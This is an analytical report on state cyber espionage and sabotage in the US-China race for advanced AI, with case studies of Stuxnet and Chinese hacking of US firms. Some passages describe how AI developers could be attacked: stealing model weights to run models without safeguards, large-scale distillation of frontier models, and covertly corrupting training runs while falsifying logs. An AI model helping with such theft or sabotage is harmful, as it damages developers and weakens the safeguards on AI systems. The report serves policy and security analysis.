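# State cyber operations and espionage in the competition to develop advanced AI

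## Why a race for advanced AI invites spying and sabotage

Governments use, or might use, hacking, theft and disruption against one another's efforts to build advanced artificial intelligence. The main rivals are the United States and China. Both have companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and intelligence services with long experience of breaking into foreign networks. The US government accuses Chinese firms and hackers of taking American technology on a large scale, while the Chinese government rejects such charges and makes its own against American agencies.

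Rivals have long spied on each other's weapons and industries, and AI adds to the motive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could impose its will on everyone else, and that fear of this may tempt rivals to act first. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even if their forecast about AI is wrong, a government that finds it plausible has a reason to learn how far its rival has got, and perhaps to slow it down.

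### What there is to steal and what there is to break

An AI model of the current kind is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and then they stay fixed. Whoever copies them can run the model, and can do so without the safeguards that its developer applies, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains in a summary of reporting by the Financial Times. (The same report put the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the middle of a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, which leaves them open to capable states.)

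Copying an advanced AI model costs far less than developing one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Total spending on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, is far higher. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

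Stealing a trained model can save a great deal. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting model weights, describes the marginal cost of reusing a stolen model as negligible. This is slightly overstated, because the thief still needs chips to run the model, and many of them to serve millions of users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of advantage and make the race worse. As of December 2025, however, the *International AI Safety Report* had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights.

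Research methods may be worth as much as model weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and making training data. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of that work. A stolen method can also be used in the next model, even after better models have made stolen weights out of date. Methods can also be stolen without hacking a network, because employees remember them.

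Model outputs are the easiest thing to reach, because companies sell them. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model on the questions and answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Chip designs are harder to use, because a rival that has them still needs a factory able to make the chip.

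AI development is also vulnerable to sabotage. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one calculation for weeks or months, and someone who quietly altered its data or code could leave the developer with a worse model and no obvious cause. Cutting a data centre's power stops it, and cutting its cooling forces it to shut down before the chips overheat. Hendrycks and colleagues list options ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They want the threat of such attacks to deter any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

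Even a government that only wants to sabotage a rival's AI project must first spy to learn what the rival is doing and where. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that a stand-off built on threats of sabotage stays stable only if states can see well into each other's projects.

### Spy or saboteur?

Espionage means secretly obtaining information without damaging the target. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, degrading or delaying a rival's project or equipment. Prepositioning, which lies between the two, means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later if desired. Any of these can be a covert operation, meaning that the sponsor intends its role to stay unacknowledged even if people notice the effects.

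The differences between spying and sabotage are clear in principle but mostly disappear inside a network, for reasons that Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). A state can develop and build a missile on its own soil, but a serious cyber attack needs months or years of preparation inside the target's systems, because the attacker has to learn how that particular network works. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, followed long reconnaissance of this kind, as did the attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. There is some evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout began as an espionage operation and only later became an attack. If so, even the intruders may not have known at the outset whether they were spying or preparing an attack.

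A defender can look for clues to whether an intruder plans to spy or to sabotage. Hidden access to a power station's controls suggests prepositioning for sabotage, since the controls hold few secrets worth stealing. A burst of messages between the intruder and its planted code may mean that an attack is near, but routine spying can produce the same burst. An AI laboratory would find the two aims especially hard to tell apart, because mapping the software that manages a training run helps an intruder both to copy the developer's methods and to spoil the run.

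An intruder also cannot easily reassure the defender that it is only spying. Admitting to the access would mean losing it, and the defender would have little reason to trust a promise only to read files when the same access could later be used to wipe them. Spies also cause damage by accident. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), Buchanan cited Edward Snowden's account that Syria lost its internet connection in 2012 because someone attempting espionage made a mistake, though Buchanan was unsure whether the details were true. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) worries about the most serious case, in which a nuclear-armed state mistakes espionage for an attack on its deterrent.

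### The cybersecurity dilemma

International relations scholars call this kind of problem a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety look like threats to another, which responds in kind. John Herz proposed the idea in the 1950s, and Robert Jervis added in the 1970s that the danger is greatest when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell the two apart. Neighbours worry less about walls than about tanks, for example, because walls cannot move.

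Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied this to hacking. The argument runs as follows.

1. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack has to enter the target's network well in advance. Finding flaws, writing tools, obtaining permission and moving about unseen all take time.
2. A state that wants only to defend itself also gains by intruding, because a rival's systems reveal its methods and its current victims. In the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers and used what it learned to improve its own defences.
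3. The state that discovers an intruder cannot see the motive, and it has good reason to assume the worst.
4. The usual ways of calming a rivalry work badly here. A government can put its tanks on show, or scrap them in front of inspectors. If it reveals its hacking tools, the rival closes the holes that they depend on.

Each side then has grounds to intrude further, even if neither wants a fight.

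In two episodes relevant to the third step, American officials misread intrusions, though neither misreading led to the use of force. In 1998, at a time of tension with Iraq, intruders broke into US military networks, and officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to hamper a deployment. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Around the same time, in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze, Russian intruders spied on unclassified American networks. They only collected information, but the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

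In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), Jon Lindsay accepted that states have strong incentives to intrude but saw "a logical leap" from there to instability between them. A failed act of sabotage exposes the intruder's tools and ends the spying, so a state with a good source inside a rival's network will often prefer to keep spying. Buchanan replied that the record is mixed, and that the fear is that a state will discover an intrusion during a crisis, when leaders may be less restrained.

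Rebecca Slayton's objection, that states intrude for economic and military gain as well as to protect their own networks, matters more for AI. Stealing model weights is not self-defence in any ordinary sense, so the second step of the argument explains little of the spying in an AI race. The desire for gain explains it well enough. The third step still holds, because the victim is just as unsure what the intruder will do next.

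### Knowing who did it, and proving it

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an operation, and with what confidence. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree, and that investigators establish it by accumulating clues of uneven quality.

Investigators can link break-ins when attackers reuse servers and domain names, which they often do to save money. Attackers also reuse code, and rare tools are stronger evidence than common ones. Researchers were fairly sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. Working hours can also be a clue. When American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers, they noted that the intruders' systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. A careful operator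 can fake office hours or plant a few words of someone else's slang, so clues like these are more useful as supporting evidence than as the main basis for a case.

Intelligence sources often settle who was behind an intrusion. In Moonlight Maze, investigators started with forensic data, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment, which few private companies could do.

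Investigators tend to be less confident about the bigger questions an attack raises. Log files can show how the intruder got in, but it is much harder to establish who gave the order. Sometimes the answer is unclear even on the attacker's side. Nye and colleagues mention Chinese hackers who worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening.

A government may know who was behind an operation but be unwilling to publish the evidence. Releasing an intercepted phone call that proves guilt, for example, would tell the culprit which phone to stop using. That reluctance gives the sponsor deniability, the ability to disown an operation because proof is missing or nobody can publish it. Outsiders must take an accusation on trust. Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* observes that when states base claims on intelligence they don't share, questions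 persist about how officials reached them. Rid and Buchanan think governments hold back too much. They argue that more detail makes an accusation more credible and improves both later attribution and everyone's defences.

### A worked example

A simple model shows why two states may keep spying on or sabotaging each other even though both would prefer that neither did. Each state chooses whether to run an operation against the other. An operation brings a gain *g* to the state that runs it and does harm *h* to the victim. The victim detects it with probability *d*, in which case the operator suffers a penalty *p*, such as sanctions or retaliation. Let *g* = 2, *h* = 5, *p* = 6 and *d* = 0.2, all invented values.

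| | B holds back | B operates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 0.8 |
| **A operates** | A: 0.8, B: −5 | A: −4.2, B: −4.2 |

The expected penalty is *d* × *p* = 1.2, so a state gains 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 by operating, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore operate. Each also suffers the harm of 5 and ends at −4.2, whereas each would have ended at 0 if both had held back. The size of the harm, *h*, does not affect the choice because a state cannot reduce the harm it suffers by holding back.

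A state gains from a cyber operation whenever the operation's value, *g*, exceeds the chance of being penalized, *d*, times the penalty, *p*. If *g* = 2 and *p* = 6, deterrence requires *d* above 1/3. If AI makes a successful theft twice as valuable, *g* rises to 4 and *d* must exceed 2/3. The penalty falls only when the victim detects the intrusion, can name the culprit and is willing to act. If a state detects half of all intrusions but can attribute only 40% of those, *d* is at most 0.2.

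The model leaves out repetition, which can make restraint worthwhile. If the game continues indefinitely and each state responds to the first intrusion it detects by operating in every later round, a state does better by holding back as long as it values the next round at least 0.49 times as much as the present one. With *g* = 4, this threshold rises to 0.86. A government that expects the AI race to end soon will not value the next round that highly.

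It also leaves out misattribution. If a state that holds back is still blamed and punished one time in ten, restraint is worth less. With *g* = 2, the chance of punishment for actually operating then has to exceed 0.43 instead of 1/3.

The model also omits domestic politics. It treats each state as a single actor with one set of payoffs, but the agencies that run these operations have interests of their own. Slayton noted that officials who describe cyberspace as favouring the attacker are often also asking for more money and authority to attack.

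## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state using malware to slow another's strategic technology. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, between about 2007 and 2010. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at much higher purity, a bomb. Iran said it wanted only reactor fuel, but the American and Israeli governments did not believe it.

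In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. The operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Fidler (2012), a law professor, wrote that the report confirmed what many people had suspected. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation, so the attribution rests largely on officials who spoke anonymously. The code also supports the attribution. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that the attackers must have tested their work on a replica of the plant running on real uranium gas, which is beyond the reach of criminals or terrorists.

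### How the code worked

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall, thin rotor at more than a thousand turns a second. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. Iran's model, the IR-1, came from an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and it broke often. Iran coped by producing centrifuges faster than they failed, and by building a protection system that shut off a failing machine while its neighbours kept running.

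The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so people had to carry the code in. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes a version that was in circulation by November 2007 and may have been in development since 2005. This version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Langner thinks the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of outside contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and then carried the malware in.

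A 2009 version of Stuxnet could spread across local networks and through USB sticks. It used several zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Symantec later traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran that the worm attacked between June 2009 and May 2010 (McCaney, 2011, *Symantec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilities*).

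Once inside, Stuxnet searched for the controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and set motor speeds. Its purpose was to reprogram them and hide the changes from the operators, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). It did this in two quite different ways.

The 2007 version raised the gas pressure by closing valves at both ends of a cascade, so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Relief valves should then have opened, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code kept them shut by falsifying the pressure sensors' calibration. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before the attack and played them to the control room in a loop while the pressure climbed. It stopped before the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and shown Iranian engineers where to look. The Institute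 for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that the code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. This could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

The 2009 version instead changed the speed of the rotors. It was programmed to speed them up from about 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About 27 days later it would slow them almost to a stop and bring them back up to speed, over fifty minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle would restart. Slowing a rotor is dangerous because it has to pass through certain speeds at which it vibrates.

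Stuxnet probably never drove the centrifuge rotors to the 1,410 turns per second it commanded, which is close to the speed at which their metal fails. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated this from the acceleration the code requested, about 0.35 turns per second every second. Over fifteen minutes, that would take a rotor from its normal 1,064 turns per second to 1,381. Vibration may still have broken many rotors at that speed.

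Many accounts say that Stuxnet also played back recorded readings during the speed attack. Langner, who had helped to spread that idea, says this was unnecessary. The malware suspended the plant's own control program, which normally wrote the latest rotor speeds into the controller's memory. Any screen that drew on that memory would have kept showing the last normal values. Operators could in principle have heard the machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

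Langner estimated that concealment accounted for more than half of Stuxnet's development cost, in a passage that Schneier (2013) quotes in *More on Stuxnet*. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the planners limited the damage because they feared discovery, and that an attack that depends on secrecy cannot be very destructive without risking exposure.

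### The damage at Natanz

Over six months from late 2009, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cameras at Natanz filmed workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment, according to *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011). Albright and colleagues, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Officials close to the IAEA told them that about a tenth of the machines could fail in an ordinary year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would be roughly 430 in six months, less than half the estimated number replaced.

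The agency's reports show where the trouble was. One section of the plant, module A26, had 18 cascades:

| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, no uranium fed | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

None of this proves that Stuxnet broke the machines. The number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 had already begun to fall by August 2009, months before the worst losses. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor power supply that the malware searched for. USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks* mentions poor manufacturing and a shortage of good parts as other possible causes.

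Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation for the centrifuge failures. The normal speed written into the code matches the IR-1's almost exactly, and the maximum speed is close to what its rotor can withstand. A bad batch of centrifuges would not easily explain why they ran for so long before failing. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation with open questions, but by October 2011 it was stating as fact that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 machines (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011).

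Iran's output of enriched uranium still rose. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) put it at about 90 kilograms a month in early 2011, 60% more than in 2009. According to the Cato Institute, the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment programme range from no time at all to Langner's two years. Lewis (2020) repeats a common figure of "a year and a half or two years" but qualifies it with "purportedly". In February 2011, according to Dawn, Albright's institute said that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Lindsay found that it slowed enrichment temporarily at best. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive".

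Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Natanz had 30 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009 and 31 in February 2011, so the working part of the plant hardly grew in twenty months. By that measure the programme was delayed by nearly two years, though Stuxnet need not have caused all of it. The amount of enriched uranium produced shows no delay, because Iran got more out of the cascades it had. Nobody can observe how much Iran would have produced if the plant had kept growing.

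The attack was expensive for what it achieved. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, of which Stuxnet was only one, and Lindsay points out that this figure excludes the intelligence agencies' existing staff and facilities. Recovery was cheap by comparison. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, and security companies around the world analysed the malware and published fixes for free once it was discovered. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, a cost-benefit study of the operation, Slayton (2017) concludes that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical equipment instead of an information network.

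### Discovery and retaliation

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found Stuxnet in June 2010. By then the worm had spread far beyond Natanz, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers. Langner says that contractors who worked at Natanz took infected laptops to other clients, whose networks had links to further networks abroad. He rules out the popular story that a programming error let the worm jump from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop and then onto the internet, because an infected controller did not hold the part of the code that spreads. The malware sent back details of each computer it infected, so the attackers probably expected it to travel. They had no way to switch off the code already running in the controllers.

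Iranian leaders played the attack down. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said his staff had caught the virus before it did harm. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Iran also built up its own cyber forces. The buildup had begun earlier, partly to control dissent after the disputed 2009 election, but American officers thought Stuxnet sped it up. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to direct internet policy. In January 2013 General William Shelton, who oversaw the US Air Force's cyber operations, said the attack on Natanz had provoked a reaction and that Iran would be a force to reckon with.

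In August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Oil production continued, but the company needed weeks to restore its office networks. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack, citing Saudi policy in the region. American officials blamed Iran, which denied it.

The other campaign hit American banks. From late 2011 to mid-2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of 46 financial companies with traffic until customers could not log in. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians, who they said worked for companies serving the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. No court has tested the charges. The group that claimed the attacks said it was protesting against an anti-Islamic film.

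The best evidence of a link to the sabotage is an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document from April 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden. Based on intercepted communications, it describes the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. It also says that Iran had learned from an April 2012 attack on its own oil industry, in which malware wiped computers much as Shamoon did four months later. That attack, rather than Stuxnet, was therefore probably the model for Shamoon. The West was also cutting Iranian banks off from international finance in those years, which would have been reason enough for Iran to attack American banks.

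### Did sabotage prevent a war or postpone it?

Defenders of the operation can argue that it delayed Iran's programme and took the place of a war. Sanger reported that the United States brought Israel into Olympic Games partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran. No state bombed Natanz for the next fifteen years. Iran accepted an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in 2015 that cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. This was a far larger reduction than Stuxnet had achieved, and inspectors could verify it.

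Stuxnet probably deserves little credit for that agreement. Iran's stockpile had grown almost tenfold by the time talks succeeded, and sanctions and the election of a new Iranian president in 2013 explain the change better. The sabotage may have helped to keep Israel patient, but little is public about the Israeli decisions that would show this. Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, because states find cyber attacks most attractive when deterrence is already working. The United States and Iran both had strong reasons to avoid open war, which left covert sabotage as one of Washington's few options.

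Critics say that sabotage taught Iran to protect itself and only delayed the use of force. Barzashka argued that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran if it wanted the bomb, because the damage was too small to matter much and made Iranian engineers more careful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she also argued that the rest of the world believed Iran had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly.

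Later events give this view some support. In a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay described Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns, and the later ones were less subtle. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and blackout that damaged centrifuges there in April 2021. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than it had before.

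Sabotage also damaged what trust there was in inspections. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. The agency called the idea absurd, but for months Iran did not let it replace the cameras.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, American bombers hit Natanz and two other nuclear sites. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought it very likely that the loss of electricity from Israel's first strikes had badly damaged or destroyed the roughly 15,000 centrifuges in the underground plant at Natanz. If so, the power cut did far more damage in a day than Stuxnet had done in years. A second, larger war between Iran and the same two countries began on 28 February 2026.

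Stuxnet does not explain those wars any better than it explains the 2015 agreement, because too much happened in between, above all the American withdrawal in 2018. A more modest conclusion is that the worm delayed the plant's growth by somewhere between a few months and two years, and made Iran more careful and more hostile. The delay was useful only if governments used the time, which they did for a few years.

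### How an AI training run differs from a centrifuge plant

A shattered centrifuge rotor cannot be restored, but an AI developer can usually return to an earlier version of its model. During training, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and everything else needed to resume from that point. Suppose a 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour. If an attacker crashes the run on day 80, the developer loses at most an hour of training, plus restart time. If the attacker secretly corrupts the data from day 30 and the developer discovers this on day 80, it must go back to the day 30 checkpoint and lose 50 days of training. A saboteur of AI would therefore have even more reason to stay hidden than Stuxnet's creators had.

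However, sabotage of a training run may be harder to hide than Stuxnet was. Developers log training runs in detail, and they can rerun a suspicious stretch from an earlier checkpoint and compare the results. An intruder might falsify the logs, much as Stuxnet falsified pressure readings, but the developer can also test the model itself on other machines. The operators at Natanz depended on readings from the same controllers that the malware had taken over.

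Ordinary failures would give the saboteur of an AI training run some cover, as they did in Iran. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty hardware. A few more caused by sabotage would not have stood out, but they would not have achieved much either, since Meta kept the run going more than 90% of the time despite the interruptions it had.

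The effect of sabotaging AI development would also be much harder to judge from outside. Inspectors at Natanz counted the cascades and measured the uranium several times a year, yet experts still disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years or not at all. No inspectors visit AI laboratories, and satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply but not whether training is going well. An attacker without a spy in the company would not know how much time it had gained, and might strike again or strike harder to be sure. A developer whose model disappointed through bad luck might suspect sabotage.

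A short delay could matter more in AI than it did at Natanz. Losing two years did Iran little harm, partly because, in Langner's judgement, it was in no hurry. AI companies, by contrast, replace their best models within months. But Natanz was Iran's only large enrichment plant at the time, while a delay at one American or Chinese AI company would leave its domestic competitors free to carry on.

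## Chinese industrial espionage and the 2015 agreement to stop it

While Stuxnet was operating in Iran, hackers in China were copying files from American companies on a large scale. The resulting dispute led to the main attempt so far by two rivals to limit cyber espionage by agreement. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. Known Chinese break-ins fell steeply around that time, but by the end of 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking its promise.

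### Tracing the hackers to Shanghai

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly blamed a unit of the Chinese army for a long hacking campaign. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), named after the company's label for the hackers, reports at least 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The hackers took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, price lists and executives' emails. They kept access to a network for about a year on average, and copied 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation in ten months.

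Mandiant first worked out where the hackers were. They usually took remote control of computers elsewhere and attacked from there, and Mandiant observed 1,905 of these remote logins over two years. In 97% of them the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and 817 of the 832 internet addresses the logins came from were in China. A tool the hackers used to relay stolen data led back to 614 addresses, all but one in four Shanghai networks, two of which served the district of Pudong.

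The company then looked for an organisation in Pudong that could do such work. Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army had a 12-storey building there. The unit recruited people with good English and training in computer networks, and the state-owned China Telecom had given it special fibre-optic connections in the name of national defence.

This is strong evidence that the hackers were in Shanghai but weaker evidence that they were in that building, because Pudong had about five million inhabitants and Mandiant did not trace a connection to the unit's own offices. The one alternative Mandiant conceded, which it thought unlikely, was that a secret, well-funded group of Chinese speakers was doing the same kind of work just outside the unit's gates. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee and had access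 to classified briefings, called the findings "essentially correct".

### The indictment and China's reply

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking and economic espionage. These were the first American criminal charges of this kind against another state's personnel. One of the five, Wang Dong, was according to prosecutors a hacker whom Mandiant had described under the online name UglyGorilla. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names six victims:

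| Victim | Its business with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear reactors in China | Pipe designs and executives' emails |
| SolarWorld | Trade case over cheap Chinese solar products | Thousands of files on costs, production and legal advice |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers |
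| Allegheny Technologies | Joint venture and trade dispute with a Chinese state firm | Login details of almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers union | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
| Alcoa | Partnership with a Chinese state firm | Thousands of emails and attachments |

Most of this would have helped a Chinese company in a negotiation or a lawsuit, and little of it was technology. Prosecutors also alleged that the unit had assigned one officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including building a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. If true, that is the clearest link in the case between the army and a company that stood to profit. The officers were in China, out of reach of an American court, so the charges were not tested at trial.

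The Chinese government responded to the US indictment of Chinese personnel within hours. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Washington had made up the facts, and that neither the government nor the military had ever taken part in cyber theft of trade secrets. It accused American agencies of hacking Chinese ministries, companies and universities on a large scale. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China also summoned the US ambassador. China suspended the China-US Cyber Working Group, which had first met the year before, so the two governments lost their main forum for discussing hacking just as the dispute became serious.

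### Spying for security and stealing for companies

American officials held that a state may spy to protect its security but may not steal from foreign companies to help its own. Attorney General Eric Holder said that the United States does not collect intelligence to give its companies an advantage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, 2014). In September 2015, Obama told a group of chief executives that he expected foreign governments to try to steal state secrets, as his own government did, but he called industrial espionage "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015).

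There is a reasonable case for this rule. Governments know that others spy on them and have agencies to spy back, but a steel company can't do the same when a foreign army reads its lawyers' emails. Unlike stealing a pipe design, learning about a rival's forces can also make people safer by preventing a dangerous misjudgement.

But the United States gave up very little under the rule. American companies already led in most of the technologies worth stealing, and American agencies excelled at the kind of spying that the rule allowed. (Obama told the same executives that "we're still the best at this".) The rule also suited the American economy of private companies better than it suited China's economy, where the state owns many of the largest firms and treats their success as a national interest.

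Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from June 2013 onwards made the American position harder to defend. They showed that the NSA had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. American officials replied that they gathered economic intelligence to inform the government and did not pass it to companies. In February 2014 the New York Times reported, from another leaked document, that Australia's electronic spy agency had monitored an American law firm's work for Indonesia on trade disputes with the United States and had offered the results to the NSA. The disputes concerned shrimp and clove cigarettes, so American businesses stood to gain from the outcome even if they never saw the intelligence. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged Chinese officers with stealing legal advice in a trade dispute.

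None of these documents showed the NSA giving a stolen design to an American manufacturer, so on the public evidence, the United States kept to its rule. The better criticism is that it wrote the rule to suit itself. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the American conduct hypocrisy.

In June 2015 the US government disclosed a much more damaging theft than any in the indictment. Hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, and taken data on 4.2 million current and former staff, ITWeb reported. A separate break-in exposed background checks on people who had applied for security clearances, and the office later put the number affected at 21.5 million. Background checks list debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a rival intelligence service could use to recruit or blackmail people with access to secrets.

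Even so, the American rule permitted the theft. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect but said he did not think the United States would have hesitated to do the same (WGBH, 2015). Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, called the theft "legitimate state espionage" (C4ISRNET, 2015). China's foreign ministry called it absurd that Washington had named a suspect while still investigating. In December, China's state news agency said that criminals had carried out the theft without government backing.

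### What Obama and Xi agreed

In April 2015, Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreign hackers, and by late August newspapers were reporting that he might use it against China. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Treasury had drafted sanctions on Chinese people and companies, but that the White House had held them back, hoping the threat would be enough.

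According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses, with a hotline for urgent cases. A group of senior experts would discuss rules of state behaviour.

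Under the agreement's wording, a government could deny a violation by saying that it had not known about a theft or had wanted the data for its own security. The agreement provided for no inspections or penalties. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records that Obama accepted that Xi could not answer for every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama also kept the option of sanctions, including for past thefts.

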